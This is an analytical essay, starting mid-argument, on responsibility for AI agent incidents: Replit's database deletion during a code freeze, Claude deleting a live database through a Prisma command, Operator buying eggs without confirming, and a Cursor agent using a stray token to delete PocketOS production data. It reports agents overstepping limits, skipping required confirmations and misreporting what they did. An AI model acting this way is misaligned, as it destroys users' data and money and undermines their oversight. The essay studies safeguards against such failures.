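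The separation has gaps. The agent can still remove a column from the development database, and the change reaches production when the user publishes the app. When Replit first introduced the split, developers had to move such changes across by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Now Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app against a copy of production, and waits for approval. This is still a lot to expect of someone who doesn't code. For instance, a user who has renamed a column must confirm the renaming when asked, or Replit drops the data in it. The separation also doesn't cover outside databases that the user has connected to the app.

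The tracking condition applies to the whole system, including its permissions. A database that rejects the agent's deletions therefore brings the system closer to tracking Lemkin's reasons, even if the model is no more obedient. But permissions are usually set in advance, while a freeze is a temporary request. To respond to it, the software would need a switch that let the user block every change until they turned it off. The planning mode that Masad promised was a step in that direction, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

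### The empty query results

The agent told Lemkin that it had deleted the database because it saw empty query results and panicked. "Panicked" explains very little, and an agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence. This agent also said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had begun the project about eight days earlier. The claim about the queries deserves more attention because a log would show whether they came back empty and whether they ran before the deletion.

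If they did, the agent might have acted on a false belief that the database was empty. Rebuilding an empty database takes little work, and programmers do it all the time while developing an app. The real records could have been there all along if the query was faulty or looked in the wrong place, in which case the deletion was partly a factual mistake. But an earlier command could also have emptied the tables, and the agent could then have found them empty and reported that as the reason for the deletion.

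Even the most favourable version of events doesn't explain why the agent broke the freeze. Lemkin had told it not to make changes without approval, and that instruction applied whether the database held records on 1,200 executives or was empty. Unexpectedly empty results in a live database were, if anything, another reason to stop and ask. A false belief could explain why the agent chose a destructive command, but not why it ran any command at all, so the case remains mainly a failure to respond to reasons.

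The statement about recovery was wrong, and it could have made a temporary loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune he would now challenge such a claim. He also thought knowing more about AI's tendency to "lie" would not have prevented the deletion.

### The case against Lemkin

The Stack was critical of Lemkin's complaints. Replit's quick-start documentation said that the rollback feature also reversed database changes, so he could have found the remedy there instead of believing a probabilistic model. The Stack also considered "production" a grand term for what looked like a quickly made pet project, and questioned why anyone would give such an agent access to a serious production system without a staging environment.

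Some of this is fair, since Lemkin had seen the agent invent data for days and had complained publicly that it lied, yet he believed what it said about whether his data still existed. He could have avoided the scare by spending a few minutes reading the documentation.

But the passage that The Stack quotes is less clear than the article suggests. It says a rollback "affects your entire development environment". A reader who assumed that live data were kept separately, as they are in most professional software, could have concluded that a rollback would not restore them. It covered Lemkin's live records only because Replit used the same database for development and live data. Lemkin also put his question to Replit's agent, which had no access to the documentation. Replit invited people without technical knowledge to use its product through that agent.

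More importantly, the objection concerns recovery. A user who knew about rollbacks would still have lost the data, but would have restored it sooner. If the app was a pet project, the harm was smaller, but that doesn't change who had control. Lemkin also called the app "commercial grade" while he was building it.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, deleted the database of a developer's personal website. In a Reddit post reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer wrote that they had decided to try Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and had lost the entire database within ten minutes. They had built the site with older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, which "never wiped my database".

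Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, gives the most technical detail. The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages for software tools. They connected Claude directly to the live database, hosted by a company called Supabase, and let it study the code, run commands and fix problems on its own. The report relies on the developer's Reddit posts, so it isn't independent confirmation.

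The command that did the damage was supposed to compare database structures. Programmers change the structure of a database through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. To work out what structure a set of migrations should produce, Prisma's software replays them from the beginning in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma usually creates and deletes this database automatically. Some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of a spare database, and Prisma empties the database at that address before replaying the migrations.

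Claude ran the comparison command, `prisma migrate diff`, and gave the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, user accounts and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

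At least two mistakes could have produced this command, though most reports describe the agent as mistaking production for a test environment. Claude might have taken the live address for that of a spare database. Or it might have known the database was live but not known, or not considered, that Prisma empties a shadow database. Antipov's report supports both readings, since it opens with Claude confusing the environments and later says Prisma treated live data as disposable. Only the agent's written reasoning from before the command, if anyone kept it, might show which mistake it made.

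Whichever mistake it was, the deletion resulted from a false belief about the facts. The developer wanted the database structure repaired, and the command was a sensible step towards that. It would have done no harm if it had been given the address of a spare database. An instruction never to delete live data might not have helped, because an agent with this false information would have seen no conflict between the instruction and the command. Minutes later, Claude stopped work, checked for damage and told the developer, apparently without being accused of anything, that the database was destroyed and that Claude was at fault. This is consistent with the idea that Claude would have acted differently if it had known what the command would do, but doesn't prove it.

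Even here, facts and reasons are not fully separate. How carefully someone ought to check a fact depends on the consequences of being wrong. Most people would check the address for a demolition more thoroughly than the address on a birthday card. The value of the live data was therefore a reason to check the address before running any command that could change that data, and an agent that properly responded to this reason might have discovered its mistake. Still, Lemkin had stated his reason explicitly, while Claude would have had to work out for itself why it should double-check an address in a comparison command.

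### The same mistake without an agent

People evidently make this mistake too. On a support forum of the hosting company Railway, azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, described personally running the same command, with the same result. The database belonged to a live business and had no backups. Another customer, bushmasterhtps (2026), had lost about nine months of records to this command in May 2026. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, that customer wrote that someone had run it by accident and did not mention an AI agent.

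Madden concludes that such disasters "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools. He has a commercial reason to think so, since his article, which appeared two days after the Opus 5 deletion, promotes Prisma 8, which needs no shadow database because it compares two descriptions of the database without connecting to one. His argument is still persuasive for this case, because a command named for making a comparison should not be able to erase a live database without confirmation. It is less persuasive for Lemkin's case, which Madden also lists, because the agent there had been ordered not to change anything. Some factual mistakes have little to do with database tools. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

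Antipov recommends a confirmation step before commands that delete data or change a database's structure. Whether that would have saved the site depends on what the developer saw. In the May case, the command contained the word "diff" and a variable, `$DATABASE_URL`, instead of the database's address. A person who did not know about shadow databases would probably have approved it. A useful confirmation step would have to describe the effect, for example that the command would empty 22 tables. Prisma 8 does something like this when it updates a development database. It lists the operations that would destroy data, and the user accepts only those.

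A restricted account would have been more dependable. If the developer had given Claude a read-only database password, the database would have blocked Prisma's attempt to empty it, whatever Claude had assumed. The same restriction would have stopped Replit's agent. An enforced permission can prevent harm from both kinds of failure because it works even when the model ignores instructions or has its facts wrong. But someone still has to identify the live database correctly. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program with full access from opening its own connection and running any command.

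### Who understood what the agents could reach

Tracing requires one person who could understand what the system might do and that others might hold them to account for it. The most likely candidates in this case worked at Replit. Its staff had designed a service in which one database held both test data and live data, and had given the agent access to it. Masad may not have known these details before July 2025, but a chief executive whose company advertises safety to people who cannot code is well placed to ask about them. He almost certainly knew that customers would hold him to account. His message to Lemkin on the day of the deletion and his offer of a refund suggest that he accepted this. The tracing condition was therefore probably met at Replit, even though the agent failed to track Lemkin's reasons.

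Lemkin came closer to meeting it than his complaints imply. After 13 July he knew that the agent could overwrite the app's database without asking. He also knew the general danger. LatestLY reports that he posted that the first rule his chief technology officer had taught him was never to touch the production database. But he did not know how Replit was designed. SaaStr acknowledges, as a possible fault of its own, that it had never considered that the preview and live versions might share a single database. As the founder of the company whose data were at stake, Lemkin could also expect to be held responsible for them. His ignorance of Replit's design reduces his share of the responsibility, but he carried on despite several days of warnings.

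Anthropic supplied the models and could know that they sometimes disobey instructions, but probably no one there knew how Replit had connected them to its customers' data.

The developer who used Opus 5 had connected the agent to the live database and let it run commands alone, so they knew what it could reach. They may never have heard of a shadow database, but they didn't need to foresee exactly how the data would be lost. The older models' clean record may have made the risk look smaller than it was. It is less certain that the developer expected to answer to anyone, since the site was a personal project and the Reddit post reads as a complaint about Claude. But other people had accounts and reviews on the site, and anyone who runs such a site can understand that its users may object if their data vanish. Being able to understand this is enough, so the developer met the tracing condition.

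People at Prisma also understood the risks. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns users that giving the same address for the real database and the shadow database might delete all their data. The company also knew that agents run destructive commands. Since version 6.15, its software had blocked the most dangerous ones from any agent it detected until a human consented. On 17 July 2026, eleven days before the Opus 5 deletion, Prisma (2026) announced that it had extended this check to another command. However, the software still emptied shadow databases without requiring consent.

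For decades, according to Madden, the makers of database tools expected users to know what they were doing and blamed them if they lost data. Railway responded similarly to both customers on its forum, refusing to attempt a recovery because the users had initiated the deletions themselves. The developer who relied on Opus 5 could dispute having initiated the deletion, since they never typed the command or chose the address in it, but they did give the agent the access it used.

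## A request to find that became a purchase

Somebody had given each of these agents the access it needed to delete a database, but giving an agent access does not authorise everything it can do with that access. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator bought a carton of eggs for a journalist who had only asked it to find some. The loss was small, but the evidence is unusually good. The journalist published his request and an itemised bill, and OpenAI admitted the mistake. OpenAI had also already measured how often the agent failed this way.

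### Wanting, permitting and enabling

Suppose someone gives a neighbour a house key so the neighbour can water the plants. The key also opens the garage, where there is a car the owner wants repaired. The owner has made it possible for the neighbour to take the car to a mechanic, but has not permitted it. If the neighbour has the car repaired anyway and passes on the bill, the neighbour can't justify this by saying that the owner wanted the repair and handed over the key.

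People who delegate to an AI agent say what they want in their request. They may also permit certain steps, either in the request or in the agent's settings. What they enable depends on the accounts the agent can reach. An account's technical "permissions" count as enabling because they determine what the agent can do, whatever anyone has agreed to. An agent that treats a wish or an open account as consent will take steps nobody agreed to, even if it understands the goal perfectly.

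### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The agent, Operator, viewed web pages and moved a cursor in its own browser. Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. It needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

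On a site called Mercato, Operator found a dozen eggs for $5.99, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
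| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| **Total** | **$31.43** |

Operator reported the purchase only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout page probably obscured some of the fees. That may not fully explain the figure, because no combination of items on the bill adds up to $19.68.

The agent served several of Fowler's reasons. It bought a dozen eggs, had them delivered to the right address, and declined an Instacart membership. It did worse on price, though there may have been no cheap way to get a dozen eggs delivered. Four cartons from Mercato, the fewest that would have met the minimum order, would have cost $23.96 before any fees. If Operator took the Instacart total to be $19.68, Instacart would have looked cheaper, and part of the failure was a factual mistake, as with Claude and the live database.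 Operator had made a similar mistake with Fowler's internet bill, when it read a plan that cost $13 a month less than his current one as costing $13 a month. Still, Operator also paid a $3 priority fee, which nobody looking for the cheapest eggs would choose to do.

A mistake about the price doesn't explain why Operator bought the eggs at all. Fowler had let it add eggs to a basket on another site to check the final price, which makes sense only if he meant to decide once he knew it. Someone could still argue that buying was the natural next step, because his request mentioned delivery and he had let the agent fill that basket. He also had not forbidden a purchase, whereas Lemkin had explicitly ordered a freeze.

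### OpenAI's reason for a pause

OpenAI had a rule that should have prevented the purchase even if Operator interpreted the request as an instruction to buy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order.

OpenAI built this confirmation step into Operator because it wanted a person to see each order before it became final. The tracking condition allows a designer's reasons to count alongside the user's. The step also protects the user when the agent has misjudged their reasons. Operator placed the order without asking, so it failed to track either OpenAI's reason or Fowler's.

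Two other safeguards could have stopped the purchase but evidently did not apply. Operator was supposed to hand the browser over to the user whenever a site needed a password or payment details, which kept Fowler's passwords out of OpenAI's records. Once he had logged in, though, Instacart already had his saved card, so the checkout required no payment details and did not trigger a handover. Operator also paused on email and other sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the page. It continued after Fowler walked away, so it presumably did not treat Instacart as sensitive.

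OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation, but nothing outside the model seems to have required Fowler's answer before the order went through. Such a requirement is harder to enforce for an agent that clicks on web pages than for one that sends database commands, because the software would have to recognise which button on each site places an order.

### How often Operator asked

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which the company published on the day of the launch, reports two relevant tests. In the first, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

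- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It removed labels from emails in bulk, in two separate cases.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 21%.

The second test, run after OpenAI had added its safeguards, covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The 92% figure measures recall, so it reflects missed confirmations but not needless ones. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its users would soon approve requests without reading them.

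In May 2025, about three months after Fowler's purchase, OpenAI replaced the model in Operator with a version of its o3 model. OpenAI (2025) reran the same test on the new version and reported a confirmation rate of 94% in an addendum to o3's system card. The new version asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set, which is the most relevant result for shoppers, but OpenAI did not state how many there were. If they made up one category of average size, there were about 30. By the rule of three, 30 transactions without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 10%.

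Small failure rates add up over many actions. If an agent asks for confirmation before each consequential action with probability q, and the actions are independent, the chance that it skips at least one confirmation in n actions is 1 − q^n. If q is 92%, the chance over ten actions is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%.

| Confirmation rate | At least one skipped in 10 actions | At least one skipped in 100 actions |
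|---|---|---|
| 92% | 57% | more than 99.9% |
| 94% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

In practice, an agent's actions are not independent. A checkout page that confuses the agent once may confuse it every week, while another user never has a problem. Most skipped confirmations do no harm, because the user would have said yes. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks and skips 8% of confirmations. If these failures were unrelated, only 0.4% of tasks, or one in 250, would end in a serious mistake that nobody had a chance to stop. But they may well be related, because an agent that wrongly concludes that its user has already agreed to a purchase may both buy something unwanted and skip the confirmation.

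### What rate would be enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave people to judge how reliable a system must be, so their theory can't settle whether 92% was good enough. OpenAI's policy took into account how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. By those criteria, buying a carton of eggs is low-risk. Operator was supposed to refuse to buy shares at all, but could buy shoes if the user confirmed.

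Confirming a purchase takes the user only a few seconds, and a skipped confirmation can cost the whole price of the order, so users can reasonably expect a high confirmation rate even for cheap goods. People who shop for themselves rarely pay by accident while comparing prices, so an agent that skips the question about once in twelve purchases is a poor substitute. That is a confirmation rate of 92%, which seems too low for any purchase. A rate of 99.9% might be acceptable for one household's groceries, but hardly for transfers of thousands of dollars. For payments, a better option than raising the rate is to have the payment service refuse to charge the card until the user has approved the amount.

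The confirmation rate also doesn't measure whether the agent describes the action accurately when it asks for approval. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve eggs for $19.68, it would have complied with OpenAI's rule, but he might have agreed to a false price.

### Who understood the risk

On launch day, OpenAI told users that it had trained Operator to keep them "always in control". It disclosed in the system card, a longer and more technical document, that the agent skipped about one confirmation in twelve. The announcement did warn that Operator was a research preview that might make mistakes, but most people who read only the announcement would still have expected the agent to ask before spending their money.

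Fowler was better placed than OpenAI to know which of his accounts held a credit card, although he didn't think of it at the time. He could also have read the system card or stayed at his screen. But OpenAI advertised Operator as an agent that works independently and stops to ask at critical points, so it was reasonable for him to walk away.

OpenAI's staff could foresee the risk without knowing about Fowler's cards. The company's announcement names Instacart as a partner and suggests using Operator to restock groceries there, and anyone planning for that use could expect regular customers to have saved a card. OpenAI also knew how often the agent failed to ask. It had good reason to expect complaints, and when Fowler contacted it, the company acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The announcement credits one person as lead for "Safety and Model Readiness", so at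 least one person likely understood the risk and their own accountability for it. The purchase therefore failed the tracking condition but probably met the tracing condition. It met the tracing condition more clearly than Replit's case did, because there is no sign that anyone had measured how often Replit's agent disobeyed.

OpenAI shouldn't look worse for running the test than a company that never ran it. Under the tracing condition it doesn't, because the condition also covers people who could have found out. A competitor that released a shopping agent without measuring how often it asked for confirmation would be just as responsible, and its users would know less. The better criticism of OpenAI is that it knew the rate and still promised that users would always be in control.

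### Whether sharing a login authorises a payment

Who pays for an unwanted purchase is a separate question from who is morally responsible for it. In the United States, who pays depends largely on whether the payment was "authorised". The rules for credit cards differ from those for debit cards and bank transfers, and neither set specifically addresses AI agents.

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1026.12*, a credit cardholder generally owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if someone without authority orders over the internet using only the card's details. But a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or co-worker, with authority to make purchases, must pay for that person's purchases, even those that exceed the authority, until the cardholder notifies the card company that the person may no longer use the card.

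Fowler could argue that he had given Operator no authority to buy anything. However, the law also recognises "apparent authority", which exists when someone's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that they have authorised an agent. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by a law firm with clients in the payments industry, finds this standard arguably broad enough to cover an AI agent that exceeds its actual authority. Under the statutory definition quoted in Justia's *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, a use is unauthorised only if the cardholder also receives no benefit from it, and Fowler received the eggs.

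He might have had more success disputing the order itself. Credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss in such disputes. Instacart might then have had to pay for OpenAI's mistake, although it had only processed an order from a customer's own account.

Debit cards offer less protection. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer "furnished the access device" to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* quotes the definition of an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account" that the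 consumer can use to start a transfer. A bank password clearly qualifies, but a grocery login might not, because it opens an account with a shop, even if the customer can use it to charge a saved debit card.

It is also debatable whom the customer gave the login to. The regulation, as Lexaris reproduces it, defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could reply that the customer gave the login to the company behind the agent. But Operator's users typed their passwords themselves, in a mode where OpenAI said it collected nothing they entered. Customers have two firmer protections. The CFPB states that a bank cannot increase a customer's liability for carelessness, and that no contract can waive the rights the law provides.

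Goodwin nevertheless considers the dispute between customer and bank largely settled. People who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Between customer and bank, the law comes close to treating whatever the customer has enabled as permitted. A practical reason is that the bank sees valid credentials but not the conversation in which the customer asked only for a search. The rule determines who pays, but it doesn't show that Fowler agreed to buy eggs.

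KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October 2026 that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others had warned customers to be careful about what they let shopping agents do. If a customer has authorised an agent to buy things and it misunderstands, the customer may have to pay.

The law is less settled on disputes between users and the companies that provide agents. Goodwin expects courts to decide these case by case, according to what the user said, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Fowler would have had a strong argument, because the request did not mention buying and the company admitted the failure. Most users would have weaker evidence and less reason to go to court over $31. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according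 to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

### What a signed mandate proves

OpenAI launched a payment service called ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. Users still have to approve every purchase, according to *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026). Wagman, who founded an AI company, expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time is just "a faster checkout button". If users instead approve an instruction in advance, the companies involved need a way to prove what the user approved.

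Tokens don't provide such proof. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using a token the user approved weeks earlier that still allows purchases. The shop sees a valid token, and only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. Each company's records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

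Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to connect a user's instructions to the agent's purchase through signed records called mandates. A digital signature lets other companies check who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that an Intent Mandate records the user's instructions to the agent, including limits such as a maximum price, preferred merchants or whether the purchase must be refundable. A Cart Mandate confirms the specific purchase, either because the user expressly approved it or because the agent acted on the earlier instructions.

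If Instacart had required a mandate before charging Fowler's card, it would probably have rejected the order, since he had approved neither a basket nor an instruction to buy. A shop's computer can therefore use mandates to check whether a user permitted a purchase or only enabled the agent to make it. Investigators could also use them to see what the user had approved without relying on the agent's account.

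However, somebody has to translate the user's words into the mandate's limits. Suppose an agent turned Fowler's request into "buy one dozen eggs for up to $35" and he signed without reading carefully. His signature would be evidence that he had authorised a purchase he never wanted. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request and show the user the translated version before the agent starts, so that investigators can later compare the two. This would expose a bad translation, but the user would still have to catch it in time to prevent the purchase.

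A correct mandate also leaves the agent with decisions to make. Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for. In Goodwin's subtler example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A computer can easily check the price limit, which is a proximal reason, but the user didn't write down the distal reason, to arrive at the destination, because it was too obvious.

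AP2 does not determine who pays for such mistakes, though one of its stated aims is to give payment networks evidence that helps them establish liability. Wagman notes that no existing rule divides the loss among the user, the agent's provider, the merchant and the payment company, and suggests placing it on whoever could have prevented the harm with the least effort or expense. In the case of Fowler's eggs, that would probably be OpenAI, which could improve the confirmation step for all its users at once. The answer is less clear in the holiday case, where the family might have made its instruction clearer with one sentence.

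American Express went further than the protocol in April 2026, when it announced that it would cover certain customers' losses when a registered agent makes an error. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, to qualify, the agent must have sent the company a purchase intent that the customer authenticated, and the purchase must deviate from it. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, as with "best" or "really nice". "Cheapest" is easier to verify, but Fowler might still not have qualified, because the protection applies when a customer has authorised an agent to make a purchase and he had authorised only a search.

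American Express also plans to issue payment credentials only to verified agents, which could act only after the customer approved an intent. This would stop an agent like Operator if it had to request a new credential for each order. But Operator paid with a card that Instacart already had on file. An agent logged in to a customer's account can bypass these controls unless shops can tell the agent from its user and require a mandate before charging a saved card.

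## Knowledge divided among companies: the PocketOS deletion

Somebody at OpenAI probably knew both how often Operator skipped a confirmation and that customers would blame OpenAI when it did. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of knowledge, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody does. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and they overrate it. The two groups together have everything that tracing requires, but no single person does, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

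The division also makes the harm more likely, because programmers have little reason to warn anyone if they don't expect to be held responsible for an attack, and commanders who overrate the weapon are unlikely to see a need to ask.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Four companies were involved, and each knew something the others did not.

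### The deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments, customers and vehicles. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway. It used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

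According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

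The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

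In his post, Crane gave 30 hours as the time since the deletion, but reports often describe it as the length of the outage. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), for instance, describes 30 hours of chaos. When Crane wrote the post, his customers were working again with the old backup, but three months of records were still missing. Railway recovered these on 26 or 27 April, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the data were back "apparently in full".

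The log of the agent's session is better evidence than the confession the agent wrote for Crane. Crane later went through the log on screen with ServiceNow, a business-software company. According to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, the log shows that the agent discovered the keys by itself and reached production. This supports the central part of Crane's story, that nobody gave the agent the token for this task.

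The agent responded to one of Crane's reasons, getting the staging task done, but not to his reason for creating the token or his much more important reason for keeping the production data. It may also have had a fact wrong. In the confession, it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether staging and production shared the volume. But nobody had asked it to delete anything from staging either, so a mistake about the volume would explain only part of what it did. The tracking condition failed on both counts.

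The confession also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Whoever wrote the rule had a different accident in mind, and taken literally it does not cover a command to a hosting company. Crane counts it as violated, and he is right if we go by its purpose, since losing a production database is far worse than losing some versions of a program.

### Crane's account and Railway's

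Railway responded on its blog four days after the deletion, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post reprints the command the agent sent, which matches Crane's account.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Nothing warned PocketOS that a token made for managing domains could delete data | Narrower tokens existed, but the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious |
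| The deletion | Railway's API asked for no confirmation | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also had "disaster backups" at another site |

The two accounts conflict mainly over the token. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab writes that an account token gives access to everything in a customer's account, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, or even a single environment within it. Outside apps use a separate system and get only the permissions a user has granted them. The agent found an account token, the broadest kind, but Crane was wrong to say that narrower ones did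 not exist.

He seems to have been right about operations, though. The levels Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens limit where the holder can act, but not what the holder can do there. Crane needed to manage web domains, presumably including those of the live service. A token limited to the production environment would have been enough, but it would probably still have let the agent delete the production volume. Since a narrower token might not have saved the database, leaving the token where an agent could read it was a bigger mistake. Crane came to a similar view. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

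Leib quotes a statement in which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions. The word "granted" is misleading, because PocketOS had made it possible for the agent to use the token by leaving it in a readable file, but had not given the agent permission to use it.

Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". This was in effect true of the backups that customers could see and restore themselves. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) argues that a copy which disappears along with the original is not a real backup. Railway's disaster backups were real, but they were meant for hardware failure or natural disasters, and Crane evidently did not know that they could help him. More than a day after the deletion, he was still waiting for Railway to tell him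 whether any recovery was possible.

Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Both accounts can be true only if "connecting" refers to a later conversation. In that case, the restoration took no more than half an hour, but the emergency lasted about two days, and for most of that time the people who could restore the data were not dealing directly with Crane.

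### Railway's fixes

Railway changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. This is a good remedy because it works whether the mistake comes from an agent, a script or a programmer. If the delay had been in place in April, Crane could probably have undone the deletion that afternoon. A deletion would still become permanent if nobody noticed it within 48 hours.

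Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His suggestions included typing the volume's name, which an agent can do, and approval by text message, which an agent could not complete unless it could also read the messages. On Hacker News, a programming forum, several people objected that an agent would answer "yes" to a warning from an API. One programmer had built interfaces that respond to a dangerous request with a list of everything it would destroy and a code the caller must send back to proceed. Another thought that agents would automate this step too, and that only restricted permissions would help.

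Which of them is right depends on why the agent acted. If it mistook the volume for one that belonged only to staging, a list naming the production database might have corrected it before it deleted any data. If it would have gone ahead even after seeing the list, the list would only have delayed the deletion by a few seconds.

Railway did less about tokens. Abdelwahab promised to "take another look" at how users choose them. He also presented a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators block certain actions by other team members. At the time it offered two restrictions, both on exposing services to the public internet, and neither would have prevented the deletion of a volume.

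He also recommended connecting agents through Railway's server for MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. The server offers agents a fixed set of tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no long-lived token stays on the computer. Crane had warned against this server because he believed it relied on the same unrestricted tokens, but Abdelwahab's description contradicts that. An agent that finds an old token in a file can still send commands directly to the API, as the one at PocketOS did, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he writes that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

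### What each company knew

Crane knew that an agent was working on his code and that his files contained a token for Railway. He did not know what the token allowed, and he seems to have learned only afterwards where Railway kept the backups. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. In his post, he blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Several commenters on Hacker News were annoyed that he never blamed PocketOS, although he later admitted the mistake with the token. He never doubted that his customers would hold him to account, and he spent the weekend getting their businesses running again. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, he would be one of the commanders.

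Cursor knew that its agent could disregard instructions. Its Plan Mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. In December 2025, according to Crane, an agent ran commands after a user had told it in capital letters to run nothing, and a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. Cursor could not have known what Crane's token allowed, but it surely knew that programmers leave tokens in files and that an agent with command-line access can find and use them.

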